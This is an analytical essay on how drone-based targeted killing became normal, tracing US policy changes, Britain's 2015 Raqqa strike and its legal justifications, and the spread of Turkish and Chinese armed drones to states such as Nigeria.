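No judge examined the evidence against al-Awlaki before he died. Senators saw the legal memoranda justifying his killing only after holding up the judicial nomination of one of the lawyers who wrote them. A court released large parts of one memorandum to the public in 2014.

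### Rules that each president rewrote

In May 2013 Obama approved written rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", a category his administration invented. The rules did not cover Afghanistan or Iraq. A target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Planners needed "near certainty" that he was present and that no civilian would die, and they had to conclude that capture was not feasible and that they had no other reasonable way to deal with the threat. Blank sees this as an attempt to reduce disagreement with allies without giving up the claim to be at war. The government presented the stricter standards as policy rather than law, so the next president was free to drop them.

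They also did not prevent serious mistakes. That December, a drone attacked a wedding procession in Yemen. The United States maintained that it had targeted members of al-Qaeda, but Human Rights Watch reported that as many as twelve of the dead may have been civilians.

Donald Trump replaced the rules in 2017. He removed the requirement of an imminent threat to Americans, which made ordinary members of a group eligible targets, and he let officials in the field act under a general plan for each country instead of having Washington review each strike. The stated standard was still near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, but some of the country plans relaxed it for adult men. Joe Biden suspended these rules when he took office. The rules he signed in October 2022 restored the near-certainty standard and required the president's approval before officials could add a person to the target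 list, though they exempted strikes in defence of American or partner forces. CBS News reported that Trump's second administration withdrew Biden's limits in early 2025, gave commanders more freedom and widened the range of people they could attack.

The rules changed with the party in power, but the programme continued under every president. By 2025 officials were arguing about who had to approve a strike and how sure they had to be, but rarely about whether the United States should carry out such strikes.

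### The case for the strikes

Blank, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, makes an argument that critics often pass over too quickly, which is that targeted killing fits that law's most basic rule, to distinguish fighters from civilians. Those planning a targeted killing start with a particular person, ask whether he is a lawful target and then check that the man on the screen is the right one. A drone can watch a house for days, record when the children leave and wait for a better moment, whereas a pilot or an artillery crew may have minutes. Blank adds that in war the word "assassination" refers only to treacherous killing and to refusing quarter.

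These points are strong when the target is a known commander. They are much weaker for signature strikes, because the attackers have not identified the people they are targeting. A camera can show precisely where a man is without showing who he is. Officials also damaged their own case by overstating it. In 2011 they claimed that a year of strikes had killed no civilians. That claim, which Blank calls "misguided and fanciful at best", gave journalists a reason to look for civilian deaths.

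Defenders also compare drone strikes with invasions, and a missile almost certainly kills fewer bystanders than a ground war. But Blank herself thinks the United States probably would not have pursued its enemies from Yemen to Somalia and the Sahel if that had required conventional forces. In many of these places the realistic alternatives were to have local allies arrest people or to do nothing, and drone strikes look less humane compared with those options.

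It is also uncertain whether the strikes worked. Some experts find that killing leaders disrupts an armed group and forces the survivors to spend their time hiding. Most of the studies that Blank reviews find no clear effect, or a harmful one, because dead leaders become martyrs and their successors may be worse. The answer depends largely on how success is measured, since strikes that leave a group still plotting, but less competently, can be counted as a success or a failure.

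### Bin Laden and the objectors

On 2 May 2011 American commandos killed bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The killing was unusual because soldiers carried it out in person and the president announced it at once. Attorney General Eric Holder called it "an act of national self-defense". Some people soon asked whether it had been a summary execution, but few governments wanted to raise the question. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, whose organisation had repeatedly expressed concern about targeted killing, said he was "very much relieved by the news that justice has been done".

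Jose (2017), in *Not completely the new normal*, treats this reaction as the beginning of a norm permitting targeted killing. Her study follows Human Rights Watch, which had earlier rejected the American arguments outright and told Obama in 2010 that treating the whole world as a battleground undermined international law. After the raid, it said only that it lacked the information to judge whether the killing was lawful. It then became more active and more hostile in tone, but Jose reads its later campaigns as an effort to keep the new norm narrow because it could no longer prevent it. The organisation demanded that the CIA hand the strikes over to the armed forces, that the government investigate civilian deaths, and that human rights law govern attacks away from recognised battlefields.

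It also warned that other countries might follow the American example. In 2012 one of its officials asked whether Russia could now lawfully poison someone in London whom it linked to Chechen terrorists, and whether China could attack a Uighur activist in New York.

Jose credits the campaign with partial success because in 2016 the administration published its casualty figures, and Obama ordered future presidents to do the same every year. But Trump revoked the reporting requirement in 2019. Her larger claim also needs some caution, as she partly recognises by calling the acceptance "perhaps temporary". Bin Laden had publicly taken responsibility for mass murder, so a government could welcome his death without accepting any general rule about whom states may kill. Still, it became harder for governments that had welcomed his death to object on principle to the next such killing.

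### Quasi-secrecy

The objectors faced a further difficulty, because for ten years there was hardly anyone in the American government with whom they could argue. Banka and Quinn call the reason quasi-secrecy, a combination of official silence and selective disclosure. In their model it has four stages:

1. The government secretly permits something it used to forbid.
2. Reports of the practice appear in the press, and officials refuse to confirm or deny them.
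3. Officials leak flattering information about it while the formal secrecy continues.
4. If opposition remains weak, the government admits the practice and defends it, but still keeps back whatever it likes.

The evidence fits this sequence fairly well. Robert Gibbs, Obama's first press secretary, recalled being told when he took the job not even to acknowledge that the drone programme existed. But David Ignatius, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, found the White House willing to discuss it with him when the coverage stressed precision. At Harvard in 2011, someone asked Brennan whether the CIA had a drone programme. He answered that if it did, it would surely use the "utmost care", and the audience laughed. The audience knew about the programme, but Brennan still did not have to answer questions about it. He did not explicitly acknowledge the strikes until April 2012.

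A *Washington Post* poll in February 2012, nearly three months before Brennan's admission, had already found 83 per cent support for the policy. Congress did little. In 2013 the Senate's intelligence committee voted 13–2 to make the CIA disclose how many people its strikes killed, but the full Senate dropped the requirement the following spring. The official figures drew little reaction when they came out in 2016. Banka and Quinn suggest that many people assumed a major debate about targeted killing had taken place years earlier, though it never had.

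In *Article Review 117*, Lester and Lacquement (2019), two scholars at the US Army War College, find Banka and Quinn's concept of quasi-secrecy interesting but the evidence for it weak. They see no evidence that anyone intended secrecy to make the practice acceptable, since covert operations need secrecy anyway. They think new technology and the authorisation of war explain the change at least as well. The two sides disagree about intent less than it seems, because Banka and Quinn themselves say that quasi-secrecy grew out of several pressures, including promises of silence to Pakistan and Yemen. The rival explanation is harder to dismiss. Americans may have supported the strikes simply because they were at war with al-Qaeda and no American pilots were dying, in which case full disclosure in 2002 might have produced the same poll results.

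Like targeted killing, the CIA's interrogation programme began in secret after 2001, with legal memoranda to protect those who carried it out, and became public through leaks. Yet opponents in Congress and the bureaucracy forced the government to abandon it, so secrecy and leaks cannot be enough to make a forbidden practice normal. For targeted killing, they probably delayed the argument until the practice had a record that its supporters could defend.

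### Eroded or transformed

Whether the assassination ban survived depends partly on what one thinks it forbade. Pratt (2022), in *Normative Transformation, Prohibitions, and International Politics*, objects to the idea that norms "die" in such cases. The officials responsible called assassination unlawful and denied that they were doing it. Anyone who declares the norm dead is therefore siding with their critics in a dispute about what "assassination" means.

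Pratt describes three changes that together made a forbidden act routine. Officials began to class the killing of terrorists as war rather than assassination. The armed drone gave them new options. New relationships between government agencies also created new authority to kill, as when the CIA gained the power to add names to its own list. In *Targeted Killing and Assassination* (2022), a chapter of the same book, Pratt concludes that the prohibitions still influence how the United States uses force, but that what they prohibit has changed.

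The Church Committee's own position supports this view. The committee would have lifted the ban when a president used force in accordance with the War Powers Resolution, and the 2001 authorisation expressly invoked that law. By the committee's strict standard, an attack on a leader of the group behind 11 September was therefore arguably not an assassination. The argument is weaker for the associated groups that the executive later brought under the authorisation without asking Congress.

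The ban also still had some influence on the people who worked under it. Elliot Ackerman, a former CIA officer, wrote that most of his colleagues felt they were violating Executive Order 12333, even though the agency's lawyers had assured them they were not.

Trenta has the best reply to Pratt. He argues that lip service can destroy a norm, because officials can keep praising a ban while redefining it to allow whatever they had planned. Between 1984 and 1986, Reagan's lawyers first decided that the ban protected only heads of state and then found a legal justification for bombing one. "Transformed" more accurately describes what officials said and how the law developed after 2001. But the ban restrained officials very little once they alone could decide, in secret, what it covered.

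Other governments paid more attention to American practice than to the theory behind it. Pratt notes that targeted killing has since become fairly routine for Britain, and more common in Israel now that the United States no longer disapproves. American allies did not copy the interrogation programme, which the United States itself gave up.

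## The United Kingdom in 2015: an ally adopts the legal argument

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone fired a missile at a vehicle near Raqqa, the Syrian stronghold of the armed group Islamic State. The strike killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff whom the government accused of directing terrorist plots against Britain. It also killed another Briton, Ruhul Amin, and a Belgian.

Britain had previously used armed drones only in Afghanistan and Iraq, where it was openly at war. The House of Commons had voted down strikes on the Syrian government in 2013. When it approved strikes on ISIL in Iraq a year later, it insisted on a separate vote before any strikes in Syria.

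### One strike, two explanations

On 7 September, the Commons' first day back after the summer, Prime Minister David Cameron told MPs about the strike (Hansard, *Syria*, 2015). He argued that Britain had no other way to stop Khan, because that part of Syria had no government to work with, Britain had no troops there to detain him, and nothing suggested that he would ever leave. The Attorney General had confirmed that there was a legal basis, and senior ministers had then agreed to strike if an opportunity arose. Cameron stressed that the strike "was not part of coalition military action against ISIL in Syria". Harriet Harman, speaking for the opposition, asked whether Britain had done anything like this in modern times. Cameron said it had not, and called the strike "a new departure". He said he would do it again if necessary, whether the threat came from Syria, Libya or anywhere else.

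On the same day, Britain reported the strike to the UN Security Council, as Article 51 requires. The United Kingdom's *Letter dated 7 September 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (2015) invoked "individual and collective self-defence". The individual claim matched Cameron's. The collective claim was that ISIL was attacking Iraq, so Britain could lawfully attack ISIL in Syria in Iraq's defence. Cameron had not mentioned this second claim, which seemed to make the strike part of the campaign he had just separated it from.

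The difference affected what Britain had to prove. If the strike was part of the war Britain was already fighting in Iraq, Khan could be targeted simply as an enemy fighter. The claim of collective self-defence did not depend on imminence, because ISIL's attack on Iraq had already begun. If the strike was separate from that war, the stricter peacetime rules probably applied, and ministers had to show that Khan's own plots amounted to an imminent armed attack on Britain.

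Government lawyers soon agreed with the ambassador. In October, answering a threatened court challenge, they said it was "fundamentally mistaken" to think the strike had taken place outside an armed conflict. Sir David Omand, a former senior intelligence official, said he had read Cameron's statement several times to try to reconcile it with the letter. He decided it was a political statement, meant to reassure MPs that the government had not defied them.

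### The parliamentary inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Harman now chaired, largely agreed with Omand in *The Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2016). It accepted that the strike was part of the armed conflict with ISIL that had spread from Iraq. It saw the departure as constitutional, because by a recent convention the Commons debates military action beforehand except in an emergency, and Cameron had used the exception in a country that MPs had expressly excluded.

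That explains his choice of words, but not his promise to act in Libya or anywhere else. When the committee asked about this, Defence Secretary Michael Fallon replied, "There is no policy of targeted killing." But he also cited the June 2015 attack in Tunisia, in which a gunman murdered 30 British tourists on a beach. If Britain had known that the attack was being planned at a camp in Libya and had no other way to prevent it, Fallon said, it would have been justified in striking the camp. Britain was not in an armed conflict in Libya. The committee concluded that, whatever the government called it, it did have a policy of using lethal force against suspected terrorists outside armed conflict, as a last resort.

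Fallon did reject one American position, saying that Britain considered itself at war with ISIL only in Iraq and Syria, not wherever its members might be. But he also said that Britain would apply humanitarian law to any military strike, and that this would satisfy any human rights obligations it had. The committee replied that humanitarian law does not apply outside armed conflict, and that Fallon's approach therefore "ends up in the same place as the US policy".

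The committee did not oppose every such killing. It thought the European Convention on Human Rights might even oblige a state to kill if nothing else would stop an imminent attack. It mainly wanted the government to explain its legal position, partly because pilots, intelligence officers and ministers could otherwise face prosecution for murder. Turns (2017), in *The United Kingdom, Unmanned Aerial Vehicles, and Targeted Killings*, argues that the committee was too confident that the Convention protects anyone Britain kills abroad, since the courts had not settled the point.

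The government replied to the committee's 110-page report in October 2016 with a few pages, according to Just Security's *UK Government's Disappointing Dodge on Drones*. The government dismissed the question of which law governs a strike outside armed conflict as "hypothetical", though it expected the law of war to be "an important source" for any military operation. The committee objected that this came close to letting a state choose which law applies by choosing the means it uses. On the government's reasoning, a suspect in Libya would have less legal protection if Britain sent a drone than if it sent police officers.

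Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee separately examined the evidence against Khan. It reported in 2017 that he had posed a very serious threat. But it said it could not assess how ministers had decided that this threat amounted to an armed attack, because the government had withheld the original papers.

### Imminence in London, Canberra and Washington

Ministers may have approved the killing in May, up to three months before it happened. Webster's test from the *Caroline* affair requires a threat that leaves no moment for deliberation, so it is hard to call this one imminent. In its evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, the government argued that Khan had the intent and ability to attack, that an attack could come at any moment without warning, and that only an air strike could feasibly stop him. It concluded that the test of imminence was "therefore satisfied". But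 the lack of an alternative shows only that force was necessary, since Khan would have been just as hard to arrest if his plots had been a year from completion.

British lawyers had been loosening the test of imminence for some time. In 2004 the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, told the House of Lords that an attack could be imminent even if nobody knew where it would come or what form it would take. He still rejected the Bush administration's doctrine of pre-emptive force against more remote threats. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups. One repeated Goldsmith's point but required "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack was imminent. The principles drew on private discussions among officials from several governments. The law professor Marko Milanovic later complained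 that powerful states had met and written "principles that look good to them".

In its 2016 reply, the government stated that imminence could not depend "solely on temporal factors". In January 2017, Attorney General Jeremy Wright endorsed Bethlehem's principle as part of the modern law. His Australian counterpart, George Brandis, took a similar position that April. In Australia's view, a state may strike when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. *New technologies and legal justification* (Birdsall, 2022) describes this "last window of opportunity" as a shift away from a purely temporal test.

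The campaign group Reprieve, quoted in Statewatch's *UK*, argued that the British definition "matches almost exactly" the American one. The two are close, but the wording differs in a way that could matter. The leaked American paper of 2013 did not require clear evidence that a specific attack would happen soon. Goldsmith's sentence, which the British government repeated in 2016, does not require evidence of where the attack will happen or what form it will take, but still assumes evidence that one is imminent. The Australian version also refers to an attack that the enemy is committed to launching, while the American version depends more on the kind of person the target is.

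Fallon's evidence narrowed that gap. Harman asked him whether a person could be an "ongoing imminent threat" because of his past conduct and continuing commitment, and Fallon agreed that an imminent threat could exist for some time. The American government went further in 2016, arguing that once a state has lawfully used force against an armed group, it need not reassess imminence before each later strike while hostilities continue. Britain did not adopt that as a general rule, and its evidence on Khan dealt with him individually.

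### The "unwilling or unable" argument

Even if Khan was about to attack Britain, the missile landed in Syria, which had not attacked Britain and had not consented. To justify this, Cameron relied on an argument that the American government had been making for years. It has four steps:

1. A state may defend itself against an armed attack by a group that no government directs.
2. Every state must try to prevent armed groups from using its territory to attack others.
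3. If the host state can and will stop the group, foreign force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful.
4. If the host state is unwilling or unable to do so, force against the group may be necessary, and the host must tolerate it on its territory.

Lawyers usually trace the idea to the law of neutrality, which requires a neutral country to prevent warring states from using its territory as a base. If it fails, the harmed state may act there itself. The United States made a similar argument in 1970, when it attacked North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia. But the law of neutrality developed for wars between states, and much of it is older than the Charter's ban on force, so it cannot by itself show that the Charter contains the same exception.

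The argument is easier to accept when the host government is unwilling to stop an armed group than when it is unable to. A government that shelters the group has broken its duty to its neighbours, so it seems fair that it should lose some protection. But one that is trying and failing to defeat the group may have broken no duty, and foreign missiles can still hit its territory. Supporters reply that the attacked state should not have to endure bombings just because its neighbour is weak.

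Critics' main objection is that the attacking state judges its own case. It decides that the host has failed and acts on that decision, usually without showing anyone its intelligence. Turns calls the standard "subjective and potentially abusive". Cameron said there was no government in Syria "we can work with", which combined two facts. President Bashar al-Assad's forces did not control Raqqa, so Syria could not arrest Khan. But Assad's government was also fighting ISIL and had offered to cooperate, and the Western states refused because of its atrocities. They had good reasons to refuse, but because they would not ask Syria for help, they were poorly placed to certify that none was available.

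A state acting in self-defence always judges its own case at first, since nobody expects a government under attack to wait for a court. Outsiders can see an invading army, but here they have to assess a secret plot and the intentions of the government of the country where the plotters are. The American lawyer Ashley Deeks proposed in 2012 that a state should normally ask that government to act, give it time and assess its capacity before using force. Those steps would at least give outsiders something to examine, but no treaty requires them.

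### Who accepts it

The United States used the phrase "unwilling or unable" in September 2014, when it reported its first air strikes in Syria to the Security Council. Canada followed in March 2015. Turkey made the same claim in July, citing Article 51 for its own action in Syria (Security Council Report, *S/2015/563*, 2015). Australia (2015) wrote to the Council two days after Britain did, saying that it was acting in the collective self-defence of Iraq, and it too called Syria unwilling or unable. Cameron used the phrase himself that November, shortly before the Commons approved strikes in Syria.

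Other coalition members were more careful. France (2015) called ISIL "a direct and extraordinary threat" to its security and relied on Article 51 without using the phrase. Germany and Belgium argued that Syria did not control the area from which ISIL operated. That argument covers Raqqa but would not cover a town under a functioning government that refused to act.

Syria protested in September 2015 that any state operating on its territory without consent was violating its sovereignty. Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador also objected, and Mexico and Brazil have since persistently criticized the argument at the UN. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly declared that Article 51 is restrictive and that states should not reinterpret it, but its declarations are general and do not name the argument. Russia threatened in 2002 to strike Chechen fighters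 in Georgia on similar grounds, but it condemned the American strikes in Syria because the Syrian government had not agreed to them.

After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the Security Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" against ISIL in the territory it held. The Joint Committee on Human Rights read this resolution as support for the British position. But the Council also told states to comply with international law. It neither authorised force nor mentioned self-defence, so governments that disagreed about the law could all vote for the resolution.

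### What silence means in law

Perhaps a dozen states have expressly endorsed the "unwilling or unable" argument, and roughly as many have individually criticised it. Most others have said nothing, so the argument's legal status depends heavily on how one interprets their silence.

International law sometimes treats silence as consent. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded Cambodia a temple on its border with Thailand, largely because Thailand had not objected for decades to a map that placed it in Cambodia. In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted a more general test, under which states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

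Lawyers who read the silence over Syria as acceptance argue that it passes this test because the strikes were public, the states responsible explained them in letters to the Security Council, and every country has an interest in the rules on force. They say a government that thought those rules were at risk could have objected in a short statement.

Those who disagree answer that many governments had no practical reason to object. Thailand stood to lose a temple, whereas a small state far from Syria had no such stake and might have lost aid or goodwill by objecting. Few governments wanted to appear to defend ISIL. Mexico has also complained that letters under Article 51 reach other UN members late and are hard to find. In 2016 more than two hundred international lawyers signed a public plea against stretching self-defence to cover terrorism in this way. Many of them consider the ban on force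 so fundamental that a few states cannot loosen it while the others stay quiet.

The sceptics have the better case on the law. The British letter gave the Council two justifications, the defence of Iraq and a looser idea of imminence, so a government that read it and said nothing may have accepted either, both or neither. A legal rule needs some definite content, and we cannot infer that content from silence.

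Silence is better evidence about the norm, because other governments learn from it what consequences a strike is likely to bring. After 2015, a state planning a similar attack could reasonably expect some questions at home and little trouble abroad, at least if its target was as widely hated as ISIL. It could expect this without knowing whether the quiet governments agreed. Continued silence would be better evidence of approval if a less popular government used the same argument against a group with more sympathisers.

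Britain's public statements about the strike suggest that the older norm still had some force. The government reported the strike, presented it as lawful and refused to call it targeted killing, a term that the Joint Committee on Human Rights thought sounded "uncomfortably close to assassination". But the committee also noted that Britain had criticised the United States and Israel when it judged that their policies went too far. After Raqqa, any government that Britain criticised in this way could point to Britain's own strike.

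## Turkey and the buyers of armed drones: imitation by other militaries

Britain bought its armed drones from the United States. Turkey tried to do the same, and Washington refused.

In 1996 Turkey bought six unarmed American surveillance drones. It flew them over the mountains of the south-east, where the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) has fought the Turkish state for decades. Necdet Özçelik, a former special forces officer, says in The Intercept's *How Turkey Defied the U.S. and Became a Killer Drone Power* that the video went to an operations centre first, and soldiers in the field got the resulting intelligence about twenty minutes late. Ten unarmed Heron drones that Turkey ordered from Israel in 2006 took five years to arrive. Turkish officials accused the Israelis of sabotaging the engines and cameras, and suspected that the Israeli crews who first flew them were passing footage to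 their own intelligence service. In 2011 hundreds of PKK fighters attacked several bases at once in Hakkari province, and the army watched on video from the unarmed Herons.

The United States shared footage from American-flown Predator drones with Turkey but would not sell it armed ones, citing a possible danger to Israel, so Turkey built its own. Selçuk Bayraktar, an engineer who gave up a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work for his family's company, had shown officials a homemade drone in 2005. Ten years later, his TB2 hit a target eight kilometres away with a Turkish-made guided rocket. Bayraktar is also President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's son-in-law. The army received its first six TB2s in March 2016 and was using them against the PKK by September, according to *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, last updated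 in November 2026. MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drones are large, reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper. The TB2 is a modest example that can stay up for 24 hours but carries only about 55 kilograms and has to remain within 150 kilometres of its ground station. That range was enough to reach PKK fighters across the border in Iraq and Syria.

### The killing of Ismail Özden

On 15 August 2018 Ismail Özden, whom Turkey accused of running PKK operations in the Sinjar district of northern Iraq, left a memorial ceremony in a white pickup truck. Turkish intelligence was monitoring his companions' satellite phones and knew which vehicle he was in. A TB2 drone followed the convoy and hit the truck with a laser-guided bomb. Dozens of his colleagues ran onto the road and moved him to a second vehicle. The crew struck that one too, killing him and ten others.

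Özden was on Turkey's "red list" of wanted people, so this was a targeted killing by either of the definitions in the first section. Humanitarian law forbids attacking a fighter whose wounds have left him unable to fight, so if the first bomb had done that to Özden, the crew should not have dropped the second.

American officials avoided discussing their strikes on the record for about ten years. Turkey released video of this strike, and newspapers and television channels praised the operation for days. The Turkish government was less open about the deaths of bystanders. In August 2017 four men were preparing a barbecue near the village of Ogul, inside Turkey, when armed strangers stopped to question them. A drone then bombed the group. The next day the provincial government announced that it had "neutralized" four PKK members and injured four "collaborators", and it named the four picnickers.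 One of them, a construction worker called Mehmet Temel, died of his wounds. Police had checked the picnickers' identity papers while the men were on their way there, and the survivors told lawyers that they had not known the strangers.

Turkey also denied involvement in killings by other means. In 2013 someone shot three women from the PKK in the head at an office in central Paris. Turkish intelligence denied any part in it, and French prosecutors later reopened the case to find out whether that was true. Ankara evidently thought it could defend bombing a wanted man in Sinjar but could not defend shooting activists in a European capital.

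Most of the people killed by Turkish drones were not individually chosen. Officials credited TB2 drones with killing 449 people during the 2018 offensive in Afrin, in north-western Syria, and with locating another 680 who were then killed by other weapons. The strikes were mainly attacks on enemy forces in a ground campaign.

Turkey justifies its operations abroad as self-defence. In a statement published two days before another offensive in Syria, the Turkish Foreign Ministry's spokesperson claimed a "fundamental right based on international law" to act against any terrorist threat from Syria (*Statement of the Spokesperson of the Ministry of the Foreign Affairs*, 2019). *Türkiye vows to eradicate terrorists amid intensifying crackdown*, in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, traces that right to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which Turkey had already invoked in 2015 along with the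 "unwilling or unable" argument.

Turkey had a better case on imminence than Britain had against Reyaad Khan, because the PKK had been attacking Turkish forces for decades. The United States, Britain and the European Union all list the PKK as a terrorist group. But Turkey applied the same reasoning to the YPG, a Kurdish militia in Syria that it regards as part of the PKK and that they do not list. Iraq, unlike Syria in 2015, also had a government that the attacking state recognised and dealt with. Baghdad protested repeatedly, and in August 2020 it cancelled a visit by Turkey's defence minister after a Turkish drone killed two Iraqi border guard commanders, but the strikes continued.

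### Erdoğan's remarks of October 2019

On 26 October 2019 Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, died in a raid by American special forces on a compound in north-western Syria. Turkey's most-wanted list included Mazloum Kobani, also known as Mazloum Abdi, who commanded the Syrian Democratic Forces, an alliance led mainly by the YPG that had fought Islamic State alongside the Americans. That week Al-Monitor's *Turkey steps up campaign against Mazlum Kobane SDF* (2019) reported that Turkish officials had begun to equate him with Baghdadi.

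Erdoğan took up the comparison in an address to his party's members of parliament, which Bianet's *President Erdoğan* dates to 30 October. In the translation by Turkish Minute, an outlet critical of him, he said that some countries find and kill terrorists they consider a threat, wherever they are, and added, "So this means they acknowledge that Turkey has such a right as well." He said the right covered terrorists with whom those countries "shake hands", and that he hoped to have good news soon.

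The English versions of these remarks differ in tone. Turkish Minute uses "kill", while the Turkish journalist Can Dündar, a prominent critic of the president, uses "eliminate" (Dundar (2019), in *President Erdogan has issued a license to kill*). In *Ankara's fight against terror set to enter new stage*, Özkan Erbay (2019), a columnist for the pro-government press, softens it to "combatting" terrorists wherever they can be found. All three versions give the same inference by Erdoğan and the same remark about shaking hands. He does not name Kobani, the United States or drones in any of them.

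Reporters asked him afterwards whether he meant Kobani. According to Özkan Erbay, he declined to comment but hinted at something positive for the country. According to Dundar, he replied, "Did the United States arrive announced?" If he did say that, he came close to confirming the target and was clearly citing the American example.

Jennifer Gibson of the campaign group Reprieve wrote in the Los Angeles Times that Erdoğan had used the American drone programme as his justification. He did not go that far, and the obvious precedent for his claim was a commando raid. The difference matters little, because he was claiming a right to kill certain people with any weapon.

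Erdoğan argued that a country that kills its enemies abroad concedes the same right to everyone else. An American lawyer would object that the United States claims this right only in war or self-defence, but the US government decides for itself whether those conditions hold. Erdoğan left the conditions out, and other governments had little standing to insist on them.

Dündar replied that the two men were different because American senators had invited Kobani to Washington and President Trump had praised him. Those ties explain why killing Kobani would have caused a diplomatic crisis, but they did not make him legally immune from attack. The legal question was whether he was directing attacks on Turkey, and the quoted remarks contain no evidence that he was. Human Rights Watch had warned for years that other governments would use the American reasoning against enemies of their own choosing.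 The president of a NATO member was now using it, apparently against an American partner.

In April 2023 a drone attacked a convoy carrying Kobani and American personnel near the airport at Sulaymaniyah, in Iraq, but nobody died. Iraq's president blamed Turkey, whose defence ministry denied responsibility.

Erdoğan's speech is the clearest open appeal to another state's example in the history of targeted killing. American practice gave him an answer to Western critics, but it does not explain how the Turkish practice began. When he spoke, Özden had been dead for more than a year, and TB2s had been firing on the PKK for three years.

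### How the equipment spread

In 2019 The Intercept reported that more than a dozen countries had armed drones. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) counted 26 owners of medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, though in four of them the drones may not have been working. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation*, published in March 2025, counted 48, and the November 2026 list has 54 entries.

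These figures are approximate, because some governments hide their purchases and the list includes a few countries that arguably shouldn't count. Somalia is listed, for example, although Turkey told UN investigators in 2023 that the drones there belonged to its own forces. But the increase is far too large for such cases to explain.

At first, China was the main alternative to the United States as a supplier of armed drones. Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Jordan and Nigeria had all acquired Chinese models by about 2016, with mixed results. Jordan tried to sell its six, and a 2019 American military report suggested that crashes and poor maintenance had left Iraq with only one that worked. Turkey then took over much of the market. Of the 48 countries with armed drones in March 2025, 23 had bought their first from Turkey, and another eight had added Turkish models to their existing fleets. Between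 the start of 2021 and November 2026, Turkey supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones.

Turkish firms also train foreign drone crews in Turkey and are setting up a maintenance centre in Morocco. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them in combat against Armenia that autumn. Because this happened so quickly, Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors flew them.

A count by Small Wars Journal (2026) lists 587 drones from China in Africa, 325 from Israel, 291 from Turkey and 247 from the United States. Only 29 of the American drones date from after 2020. China's lead does not necessarily contradict this picture, because the count covers aircraft rather than customers and appears to include unarmed ones. Turkey's TB2 is the most widely distributed model in the count, with 143 aircraft in 11 countries.

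Export rules did little to slow any of this. Under the main agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, member states promise to restrict sales of missiles and drones. Its strictest rule, a strong presumption against any sale, applies to systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Reaper exceeds both thresholds, while the TB2 carries about a ninth of the 500-kilogram threshold. Turkey, a member, could therefore sell TB2s freely, and China never joined. The rule mostly held back the United States, which announced in July 2020 that it would no longer apply the presumption to drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper. The Netherlands, Spain and Italy have since armed their American drones or arranged to do so, and in 2024 India signed a contract for 31. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observes that no binding treaty deals specifically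 with armed drones and that existing agreements cover only parts of the problem.

### Nigeria

The public learned of Nigeria's first armed drones in January 2015, when photographs of a crashed Chinese CH-3A appeared on social media. From late 2017 the air force used these drones regularly against the Islamist group Boko Haram. It received two larger Chinese Wing Loong IIs in 2020 and was acquiring TB2s by 2022.

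Three later strikes killed more than two hundred civilians in total. In January 2023 a drone strike killed 39 people, according to Human Rights Watch, and the armed forces confirmed to the organisation that they had carried it out. That December another strike killed at least 85 people during a religious festival. The armed forces admitted responsibility, and the president ordered an investigation. In April 2026 the air force announced a drone attack on a "terrorist enclave" near Jilli, an abandoned village in Yobe state. Local and human rights organisations said the attack killed at least 100 civilians.

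As far as is publicly known, the air force was not pursuing a named person in any of the three attacks, so they resemble American signature strikes. From several kilometres up, a crowd at a festival may look like a gathering of fighters, and humanitarian law requires the attacker to do everything feasible to find out which it is before firing.

The legal debates in the earlier sections hardly apply here. Nigeria was bombing its own territory, so it did not have to claim self-defence or get another state's consent, and it could point to a real armed conflict with Boko Haram. The objections came from survivors and human rights groups and concerned who had died. They do not seem to have deterred Nigeria's suppliers. A year after the festival strike, a senior officer said a large number of new TB2s would soon arrive.

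Other buyers in the region had similar results. Burkina Faso received five TB2s in April and May 2022. By August its army had admitted that air strikes in the south-east had killed up to 37 civilians, and victims and their families told Reuters that the aircraft were drones. In January 2026 Niger's armed forces killed 17 people in a drone strike on a crowded market.

Drones are not to blame for all of this. In January 2017 a Nigerian jet mistakenly bombed a camp for displaced people at Rann, killing scores of them. An air force with poor intelligence can make such mistakes with any aircraft, but a drone that can stay overhead all day, at no risk to a pilot, gives it many more opportunities to attack.

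### Owning drones, using them at home and killing chosen people abroad

Many countries that own armed drones have never carried out a strike with one, though news reports often treat every new owner as following the American example. Drone Wars UK finds no sign that China, one of the largest producers, has carried out a drone strike in a conflict. The Maldives uses its TB2s to patrol the sea, and Albania flies its own along the border. Turkmenistan has shown three at military parades and may have bought them for prestige.

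A second group uses armed drones in wars on its own territory, as Nigeria does. Of the 22 states known to operate armed drones in May 2022, nine had carried out strikes at home and eleven had struck across a border. These wars can include targeted killings. The Democratic Republic of the Congo killed two commanders of the rebel group M23 with a drone in January 2024, and the group's spokesperson, Willy Ngoma, in February 2026. Ngoma's killing is harder to justify. Under the ICRC's interpretation of the law, a spokesperson, like a propagandist, is a civilian, so the strike was lawful only if Ngoma also had a part in the fighting.

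Far fewer governments select individuals and kill them in other countries. A cross-border strike alone does not put a state in this group. In January 2026 a human rights group from the Afar region accused Djibouti of a drone strike that injured three civilians in Ethiopia, and that October Niger accused Chad of attacking Nigerien territory. Chad denied it, which suggests that it did not think it could defend such a strike in public.

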